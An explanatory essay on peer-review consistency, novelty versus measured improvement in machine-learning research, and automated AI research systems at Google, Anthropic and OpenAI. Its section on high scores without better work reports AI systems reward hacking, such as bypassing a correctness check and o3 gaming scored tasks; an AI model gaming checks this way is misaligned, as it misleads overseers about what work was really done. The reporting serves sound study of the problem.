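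Being more selective would not have made the 2021 committees more consistent. Each committee recommended the papers it thought best for a talk or a "spotlight", a lesser distinction. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. If the conference had accepted only the papers recommended in this way, a different committee would have changed about 89% of the programme, which is barely better than choosing papers at random.

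Huang estimated the same quantity without duplicating any reviews, using 134,912 public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The method uses the scores to separate each paper's quality from the noise in its reviews, then simulates two committees for every paper. The simulated committees disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the years. These figures are probably a little low, because simulated committees of four, the usual size at NeurIPS in 2021, disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while the real committees that year disagreed on 26.6%.

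### Why committees disagree

Cortes and Lawrence also had the scores of all the 2014 submissions, about 6,000 in total. They treated each one as the sum of three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + the reviewer's own opinion

"Quality" here means only the part of the score that different reviewers share, which they could all get wrong. The variance was 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for how lenient or strict reviewers were, and 1.27 for personal opinion. So after the chairs had corrected for lenient and strict reviewers, half of the remaining variation was personal opinion.

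More reviewers should help, just as repeated runs help a lab. If reviewers' opinions are independent, averaging k scores reduces the variance due to opinion to 1.27/k. Quality then accounts for 50% of the variation in the average score with one reviewer, 75% with three and 86% with six, so the second three reviewers add much less than the first three. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper, Cortes and Lawrence found that a second committee should keep about 62% of the accepted papers. The actual second committee in 2014 kept about half, a difference that could have been chance. The larger 2021 experiment also found about half, so the simulation is probably too optimistic. One possible reason is that reviewers read each other's comments before settling on their final scores, so their errors don't cancel as independent errors would.

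Much of the disagreement concerned papers near the acceptance threshold. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs who had handled the 203 disputed papers for their opinions and received answers on 99. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision after seeing the other committee's reviews, and in only 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. On another measure, 24 papers received a unanimous decision from each committee, but the two decisions were opposite.

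In a survey at the same conference, co-authors who had submitted several papers together also disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. If people who know the work that well disagree so often, more careful reviewing can remove only part of the disagreement among reviewers.

Committees can agree with each other and still judge papers badly. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. To test the 2014 decisions against an outside measure, they looked up how many citations each paper had seven years later. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but significant (0.22), and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude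 that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of worth, though, and correlations usually shrink when the scores cover a narrow range, as those of accepted papers do.

### More papers, and reviews written with AI

Conference submissions have grown quickly. ICML received 6,538 in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and that its programme committee had tripled to 28,000 people.

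The evidence so far doesn't show that this growth has made decisions less consistent. Disagreement at NeurIPS was no higher in 2021 than in 2014, and Huang found no clear rise at ICLR while its submissions grew about 24-fold. Neither result covers the 2026 conferences. The NeurIPS chairs think growth does make decisions less consistent, which is plausible because a conference that needs 20,000 reviewers can't select them as carefully as one that needs 1,500.

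ICLR (2026) collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers. It accepted 5,355 papers, 27.4% of valid submissions but 39% of those that reached a decision, because many authors withdrew their papers. Halfway through the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and collusion followed. The organisers reset every score to its value before the authors' replies and assigned new area chairs, who had to estimate how each discussion would have ended.

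Many reviewers now use AI. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes an analysis in which detection software classed 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Such software often mistakes a human review that AI has polished for one that AI wrote, so the true figures are uncertain. ICLR itself ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated, but let the chairs judge the quality of those reviews.

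Two large randomised trials have tested the effects of giving reviewers help from AI. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran one of them at ICLR 2025, described in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). They randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback from a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks. It sent suggestions privately to the reviewer, who could ignore them, and it did not propose new criticisms of the paper.

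Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure overstates the system's benefit because the sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

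In the ICML 2026 trial, Kim and colleagues banned some reviewers from using AI and let others use it to understand the paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers in one group and 26.5% in the other, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the looser rule were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better. However, in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted using it in a forbidden way. The trial is therefore a good test of the two policies but a weaker test of the effects of using AI.

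*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers without considering their merits because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on AI in reviewing.

Neither trial shows whether AI makes decisions more consistent. A conference could accept 27% of papers with and without AI and still choose quite different papers. To find out, the organisers would need to duplicate papers, as in the NeurIPS experiments, and send them to committees with and without AI. In 2026, NeurIPS began a different trial, in which participating reviewers work alone, with an AI system they can question freely, or with one that gives more structured guidance. Area chairs assess these reviews without knowing which kind they are reading.

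### The case for review

Reviewers do catch serious mistakes, but a paper can get past several experts with one in it. In the 2021 experiment, some committees found incorrect proofs or faulty methods that the other committee had missed. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier test at a large machine-learning conference, in which organisers inserted a flaw into a submission and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. Automated reviewers may do better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) rates AI reviews above those of well-paid human experts.

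Review also makes authors say how their work differs from earlier work, answer reviewers' questions, and sometimes run another experiment. ICML tells reviewers that their work should help authors improve their papers as well as help the conference choose among them. A paper can improve through review even if it is then rejected, and the consistency experiments don't measure that improvement. Researchers seem to value peer review despite their complaints. Thakkar and colleagues cite a survey of 11,800 researchers in which 98% considered peer review essential to the quality and integrity of academic communication, but only 55.4% were satisfied with the reviews they received.

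Cortes and Lawrence would keep the subjective element in review. They argue that since committees will make mistakes, it is better for the mistakes to vary, because a consistent mistake would shut out the same kind of paper every time. Authors can also resubmit, and at least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared elsewhere. A borderline paper with a 50% chance at each conference has an 87.5% chance of getting into at least one of three. But a weaker paper with a 15% chance each time still has a 39% chance after three attempts, so resubmission gets more good papers accepted but also more bad ones.

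Cortes and Lawrence mainly object to using acceptance to measure individual researchers, especially young ones with few papers. Suppose that one researcher's papers each have a 40% chance of acceptance and another's each have a 20% chance. If both submit one paper, the better researcher has more acceptances only 32% of the time, the weaker one has more 12% of the time, and otherwise they tie. If both submit 20 papers, the better researcher has more acceptances about nine times in ten.

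## Do the two criteria pick out the same work?

In the fictional examples, the familiar schedule improved a model but wasn't new, and the admired architecture was new but didn't improve a model. Real research has produced plenty of each kind, along with work that met both criteria and work that met neither.

The Transformer is the best-known success by both criteria. Most language models before it were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process a text one word at a time. A Transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. One reviewer of *Attention is All you Need* (2017), the paper that introduced it, called the approach "quite strikingly different" and noted that it trained much more efficiently and set a new record in translation. The same evidence that persuaded the reviewer could have persuaded a lab to adopt the design.

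### Papers that reviewers rejected

Some influential papers did much worse with reviewers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. According to a forum post, *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, ICLR rejected the paper in 2013 with ratings of "strong reject". The post attributes the rejection to reviewers' preference for work that fits existing frameworks, but it quotes none of the reviews. The paper appeared as a poster at that year's ICLR workshop. NeurIPS accepted a follow-up, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, the same year. The follow-up made training faster and extended the method to phrases. One reviewer called it a good paper, and it won the conference's Test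 of Time award ten years later.

The objections to Mamba are better documented. The computation needed for a Transformer's attention grows with the square of the length of the text, because it relates every word to every other. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) proposed an architecture whose computation grows only in proportion to the length. ICLR rejected the paper for its 2024 conference. According to a forum user called river, in *The Rejection of The Mamba Paper at ICLR 2024*, the reviewers objected that the paper didn't compare Mamba with H3, a related model with strong published results. They also objected that it gave no scores on Long Range Arena, which one reviewer described as "the standard benchmark for long sequence understanding", that it measured speed but not memory use, and that its language tests were too narrow. Gu and Dao added the comparison with H3, in which Mamba did better,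 but the decision stood. A newer conference on language modelling accepted the paper later in 2024.

Most of these objections concern the evidence that Mamba was better, not whether it was new. A lab would also want the comparison with H3, but it would run it and then decide. The reviewers also had some reason to be cautious. Models of Mamba's type have trouble recalling details from earlier in a text, and several later models mix Mamba layers with ordinary attention layers instead of dropping attention altogether.

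*Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations and critiques, lists more cases. In 2014, NeurIPS rejected the paper on knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. ICLR rejected Adam, the optimiser on which today's standard one is based, then reversed its decision. It also rejected a distributed version of the Shampoo optimiser, which later won a track of AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms. NeurIPS 2024 rejected a paper that later won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025. Its senior author said that the key contributions had not changed significantly between the two submissions.

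Such a list can't show how often reviewers reject important work, because people collect the cases that became famous. Review committees disagree often enough that chance alone will produce some embarrassing rejections. Most of the papers on the list eventually reached a conference, so review delayed more of them than it suppressed.

### Published methods, tested again

The opposite mismatch is easier to study, because anyone with enough chips can reimplement a published method. Raffel's group did so in the retest of Transformer improvements that he recalled in 2026, published as *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021). The group wanted to know why widely used Transformers still looked so much like the original. They put more than 40 modifications into the same code and trained models of about 220 million weights. They suggested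 that the modifications that failed might work only in the narrow settings where their inventors had tested them, or might depend on details of the inventors' code.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion weights. Their advertised count of 20 modifications includes the unmodified baseline. Of the other 19, six scored clearly above the baseline on an average of 12 benchmarks, six scored clearly below it, and seven were not clearly different from it. With 19 comparisons, some differences could look clear by chance, and after correcting for this Zhao and colleagues counted only two improvements. One of the two then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion weights.

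Even two may be too many. Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of luck from three runs of the baseline and then treated the estimate as exact. They also ran their best modification, Softpick, three times, and a test that allows for the small number of runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, that is about 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. On the other hand, they trained every modification with the baseline's settings, and some might have done better with their own.

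Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, took much more care over settings. They compared AdamW, the standard optimiser, with ten rivals in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. For each optimiser they adjusted one setting at a time, keeping each change that lowered the loss, until no further adjustment helped. They then calculated

speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the rival needs

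| Optimiser | Claimed speedup | Speedup over well-tuned AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× at 0.1 billion weights, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× at 0.1 billion weights, 1.1× at 1.2 billion |
| Mars | 2× | under 1.2× on average for optimisers of its type |
| Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2× on average for optimisers of its type |
| Sophia | 2× | no significant speedup below 0.5 billion weights |

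The claims were too high mainly because earlier researchers had compared their new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW. The Soap paper tuned AdamW separately, and its claim was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

The remaining gains also shrink as models grow. At 1.2 billion weights, the faster optimisers no longer produced better benchmark scores. The speedup is measured in tokens rather than compute, and Muon and Soap use more compute per step. If each step takes 5% more compute, a 1.1× speedup in tokens is a compute multiplier of only about 1.05. Wen and colleagues predict from 16 runs that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW in a model with 7 billion weights and about 20 training tokens per weight.

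That last prediction may be wrong. Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a far larger model. Wen and colleagues also found that the advantage of such optimisers grows with the amount of data, and developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. The retest is strong evidence that the published speedups were inflated, but it doesn't show whether a frontier lab should use Muon.

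### Improvements without a new method

In the same experiments, Wen and colleagues found that tuning AdamW, an existing optimiser, gave a larger gain than any of the new optimisers did. Many papers on optimisers had borrowed their AdamW settings from GPT-3. In a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in those settings made training up to twice as fast.

*RoBERTa*, submitted to ICLR 2020 as a replication study of Google's earlier language model BERT, reports a similar result for a whole model. It found that Google had trained BERT far too little, and that with better settings and more data BERT could match or beat every model published after it. Some of the progress that researchers had credited to newer designs was therefore possible without them. By NeurIPS's definition, this finding could count as original.

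A simpler version of a method can also be more useful to a lab than it is novel. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, as having some of the benefits of an earlier algorithm while being simpler to implement. OpenAI later used PPO to train language models on human preferences.

Work that is neither new nor useful rarely gets a paper of its own, but studies that retest existing methods contain examples. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found negligible differences between common learning-rate schedules in a small Transformer, so the fictional lab's 10% saving was better than a lab should expect. Zhao and colleagues got almost the same score when they replaced SwiGLU with GeGLU, a similar and equally well-known variant.

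| | New | Not new |
|---|---|---|
| Improves models | The Transformer; Adam; word2vec and Mamba, despite early rejections | A better learning rate for AdamW; longer and better training for BERT |
| Little or no gain on retesting | Most of the Transformer modifications; Sophia in small models | Exchanging common learning-rate schedules; GeGLU instead of SwiGLU |

The table doesn't show how much work falls into each group. "New" is a looser standard here than conference acceptance, since it includes methods published only as preprints.

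### Many small gains or a few large ones

The groups may differ even more in how much they contributed to progress than in size. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues then tried to find out which changes were responsible.

They began with ablations of well-known changes, including new activation functions, optimisers and ways of encoding word positions. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, had a compute multiplier of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the changes overlapped. Estimates from other papers for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raised the total to about 76, still 290 times too small.

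Scale accounts for much of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with computing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extrapolated these trends to the computing budgets of 2023.

They identified one other change whose value grows with scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra computing into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the number of weights. Following the 2020 advice therefore wastes more computing as the amount available to a developer increases.

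| Source of the gain | Multiplier at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of weights and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are ratios of logarithms because the individual gains multiply together. The Transformer's share is log 352 / log 3,360, or 72%. Two innovations account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained.

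The 352 is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, and it is sensitive to the slopes of the fitted curves. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so the LSTM may have been a weak baseline, just as AdamW was in the optimiser papers. The analysis stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, and it includes no experiments on data, which could account for part of the missing 6.5. The exact percentages may well be wrong. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale is much more reliable, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the growth directly over the range they tested.

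If an old invention becomes more valuable with scale, a lab can also appear to make algorithmic progress without having any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixtures of experts. The series becomes about 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but it shows no progress when measured against ordinary Transformers, because its efficiency multiplier stays constant at 2.

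### What a search for small gains would miss

A system could propose changes to a training recipe, test each with a small ablation and keep the ones that help. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, most past progress came from two large changes. A system that had found all the small changes but neither of these would have gained a factor of 2.6, while the field gained more than 3,000. If progress had instead come from hundreds of small gains, the system could continue it just by running enough tests.

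In principle, small gains could still add up to a large one. Matching the Transformer's multiplier of 352 would take 62 separate multipliers of 1.1, or about 90 if they overlapped as much as the changes in the ablations did. An automated system might test thousands of proposals, so 90 successes isn't absurd. But each gain would have to be distinct from the others and persist at full scale, and the optimisers show that a multiplier of 1.3 can fade quickly.

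Small tests can also miss the best candidates. Suppose one change has a multiplier of 1.1 at every size, while another starts at 0.9 in the smallest test but grows by a factor of 1.3 with each tenfold increase in computing. After four such increases, the second multiplier would be about 2.6, but the system would have discarded that change in the first round. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of such algorithms but don't name a real one.

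The Transformer already beat the LSTM in small models, so a system that had tried it would have kept it. The hard part was thinking of it. A search that only adjusts an LSTM's settings and components never reaches the Transformer, however accurately it scores its candidates, but a system that can propose whole new architectures might.

Finding a better algorithm may not be enough either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a deliberately extreme model of algorithms that need scale:

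capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T is 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving A from 10 to 20 adds nothing until T grows too. An automated researcher could therefore make a great discovery that doesn't improve capability until its lab builds more data centres.

The same paper offers a less restrictive reading of the history. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because computing was growing quickly and those were the algorithms worth looking for. If computing stopped growing, they might look for other kinds and find them. The record is consistent with both explanations, because computing grew throughout the period.

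### What the public record can't show

Published retests make academic research look worse than it is compared with lab research, because outsiders can reimplement a published optimiser and find it disappointing but can't test a lab's secret training recipe. A frontier lab may have adopted dozens of changes because of lucky ablations.

Outsiders also can't judge whether a lab's unpublished improvements are new. An internal change might be a discovery, a rediscovery of an idea from a 1995 paper or a better learning rate, but outsiders would see only a somewhat better model in each case. Some of the factor of 6.5 that Gundlach and colleagues couldn't explain may come from innovations that few people know about.

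From what is publicly visible, labs depend heavily on published research. Frontier models still use the Transformer, and mixtures of experts and SwiGLU also came from papers. Publication as a whole can be very valuable to labs even if most published modifications fail, because the benefit of one paper like the Transformer's outweighs a great many failures.

### Understanding and scale

Knowing why a change works doesn't count toward the improvement criterion. An ablation could have shown a lab that Chinchilla's balance of weights and data was better than the one Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Later papers explained that Kaplan and colleagues had gone wrong by using small models, leaving some of the weights out of their count and keeping the warm-up period at the start of training the same length for every model size. A lab that knows this can check its other forecasts for the same errors.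 The criterion also doesn't require a change to work anywhere else. A trick that depends on a quirk of one lab's code meets the criterion for as long as the lab keeps that code, although the trick would fail the kind of retest that Narang and colleagues ran.

The novelty criterion doesn't require a result to hold at the scale where labs would use it. Few university groups could afford to show that, so a conference that required it would exclude most of them. A paper reporting a 1.3× speedup in a model with 100 million weights can be new and correct even if most of the speedup disappears in a model ten times larger.

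## What have automated systems achieved against model metrics?

Automated systems have made the training of AI models faster and found better training recipes for small models. Most of the clear successes come from a procedure in which a language model proposes a change to some code and the system runs the changed code and measures a score. If the score has improved, the system keeps the change and repeats the process from the new version. It is much harder to say how much AI has sped up a whole lab's work, where many tasks have no score and people still choose what to work on.

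### The search loop

People must give the loop working code to start from, a score, and a limit on the compute each trial may use. The limit keeps trials comparable, as equal compute does in an ablation.

The simplest version of the loop keeps only the best program so far. It can get stuck when no single change helps but two changes together would. A higher learning rate, for example, might ruin training unless another change makes the model more stable. An evolutionary version keeps many programs and gives the language model a selection of them to build on. Researchers can also train the language model on the scores, so that it learns to propose better changes.

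Luck is a bigger problem in an automated search than in a lab's ordinary ablations, because the search runs so many trials. About 16 out of 700 useless changes would beat the old version by at least two standard errors. The next change then has to beat that lucky score, so the system may reject a real improvement. As in a lab, the remedy is to retest the apparent winners with fresh runs.

### Faster training

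Google used an evolutionary search to speed up the training of its frontier models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to code and automatic tests score them. One task was to speed up a routine that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The routine splits each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrix's shape. Within days, AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tile size that made the routine 23% faster on average than it was with the rule Google's engineers had written. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

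The total fell so little because the routine takes up only a small part of the training time. If a step takes a share f of the total and becomes s times as fast, then

share of total time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, a saving of 1% means that f is about 5%, so even an infinitely fast routine would have saved only about 5%.

Saving 1% gives a compute multiplier of about 1.01, far less than the 1.11 of the invented learning-rate schedule. But the new rule does the same multiplications in a different order, so it produces essentially the same model sooner, and Google didn't have to guess from small models whether the change would harm a large one. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

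Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much smaller system called autoresearch in March 2026. An AI agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for five minutes on a single chip, and keeps the edit if it lowers the loss on text the model hasn't seen. Karpathy reported that in about two days an agent tried some 700 changes to nanochat, his openly available training code, and found about 20 that helped. When he added all of them to a model with twice as many layers, the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

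The combined multiplier is 1.12, or an average of about 0.6% for each of the 20 changes. Some of them may have contributed nothing, but luck in the small trials can't explain the whole gain, because the changes were tested again together on a larger model. Karpathy had also spent a long time tuning nanochat by hand, so the agent did more than fix careless settings. Both models were tiny by frontier standards, though, and when Wen and colleagues retested new optimisers, multipliers of about this size shrank quickly with scale.

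*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared evolutionary search with reinforcement learning on two tasks. Evolutionary search cut the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 within ten rounds of proposals. The second task was to improve the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve mathematics problems. Evolutionary search raised the model's accuracy to 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard algorithm.

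A multiplier is weak evidence of a system's ability unless the baseline is strong. The faster training recipe has a multiplier of 1.8, much higher than Karpathy's 1.12, but the search improved a weak recipe and did not come close to the best one known. Human competitors in the public contest on which the task is based had already brought the time below three minutes.

Reinforcement learning did worse than evolutionary search. It raised the average score of the proposals but not the best, because the model settled on simple ideas that worked reliably. A lab would usually rather have one excellent change than a hundred acceptable ones. Suppose one system's ideas score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, while another's score 55 with a standard deviation of 2. The best of 100 ideas should score about 75 from the first system and about 60 from the second. Training that rewards the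 average would still favour the second.

Anthropic gives every Claude model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic thinks a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

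Because Anthropic keeps the task the same, the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup is good evidence that Claude has improved at this kind of work. It doesn't show that Claude could make Anthropic's own training 52 times faster. Code that allows a 52-fold speedup must have started out very inefficient, while a lab's engineers have usually spent years tuning the code for their main runs. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain on an expert's rule is a better guide to what a search can add to code that has already been tuned. The human figure is the time needed to reach a 4-fold speedup, so it doesn't show how far a person could get with more time.

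### An open question with a score

In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of agents on a question whose answer nobody knew: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The question matters because people may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. In experiments, a weak model can stand in for the people. The score compares a method with two reference points:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

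The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, perhaps ten times as many hours as the two researchers worked. The computing cost about $18,000, or only $22.50 an hour. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

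The result didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells, so the agents nearly reached the maximum score without showing that their method would improve a real product. The transfer may have been poor because such a long search can fit a method to the particular models and data it uses. A researcher who tried hundreds of variations on one small model would run the same risk.

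People had chosen a numerical measure of progress on this open question before the agents began. A researcher's ordinary decisions about what to try next have no such measure, but Anthropic has scored them indirectly. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% five months later.

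Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had room to do better, so 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. With 129 moments, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points, and a Claude judge may prefer the sort of suggestion that Claude makes. The result is modest evidence that the models are getting better at choosing the next step, and weaker evidence about choosing a whole project, which may take months to produce results.

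### High scores without better work

A search for high scores will keep anything that raises the score, even if it doesn't do what the score was meant to measure. Raising the score this way is called reward hacking. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had made some code for AI chips 10 to 100 times faster. Outsiders then found that the system had bypassed part of the correctness check, and Sakana said it would revise its claims.

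METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at general software tasks. The rate was much higher on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks such as speeding up a training program, with reward hacking in 39 of 128 attempts (30%). One likely reason for the difference is that RE-Bench lets the agent see exactly how its work is scored.

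These rates are too old to show how often today's agents cheat, but the gap between them shows how much cheating depends on task design. Even the lower rate would be a problem in a long search. If each of 700 attempts had an independent 0.7% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be 99%. A cheat often scores far better than any honest attempt, so the search would probably select it.

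The best score from a search should be trusted less than a typical one, because cheating or luck may have inflated it. Someone has to check the winning result by a method that the agent couldn't influence during the search. Karpathy's test on a larger model was a partial check of this kind, and Google could measure whether Gemini's training took less time.

### How much research agents complete at OpenAI

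OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were together working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

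*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that this ratio should not be read as a threefold speedup. It measures how long the agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI similarly says that its counts of code and experiments are easy to collect but hard to connect to progress.

Success rates are more informative. OpenAI published new rates on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises them. Each rate is the share of tasks from researchers that agents completed without human help.

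| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the agents. Suppose half the tasks are monitoring and half are code for running models. At the rates above, agents would succeed in 52% of them. If researchers learned from experience and made 70% of the tasks monitoring, the same agents would succeed in 63%. Growing trust could also bias the figures the other way, if it led researchers to give agents harder tasks.

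Agents that succeed at 46% of single tasks are still far from automating a whole project. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, each with an independent chance of success, the agents would complete it without help about 2% of the time. A researcher would have to step in on between two and three of the five tasks on average, though the agents can still save a lot of time. OpenAI's September figures included tasks in which people had helped, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention.

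Agents have also removed smaller obstacles that an overall success rate doesn't measure. In 2026, attendance fell at the OpenAI office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. The number of questions in one of the main technical support channels also fell. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. Nobody had to make this trade, but losing that much computing would be a large sacrifice because computing limits how many ideas a lab can test.

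Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, so humans may still be doing the most valuable part of research. But Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the Transformer are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

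This reply is convincing about the pace of ordinary work but less convincing about the pace of overall progress, because Gundlach and colleagues traced most past efficiency gains to two large changes. If that pattern continues, faster testing will help most when it also helps researchers find or recognise the next large change.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures the share of work rather than results. A model could lead a quarter of the work while people led nearly all of the most important projects. METR concluded from a visit to the company that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks independently.

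In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude tested settings one by one, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says a person would normally have needed two or three days. Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks was 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged these results too.

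The amount of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on research as a whole. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. Every model implied that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the true figure could be lower if much of the new code is longer than necessary or of little value.

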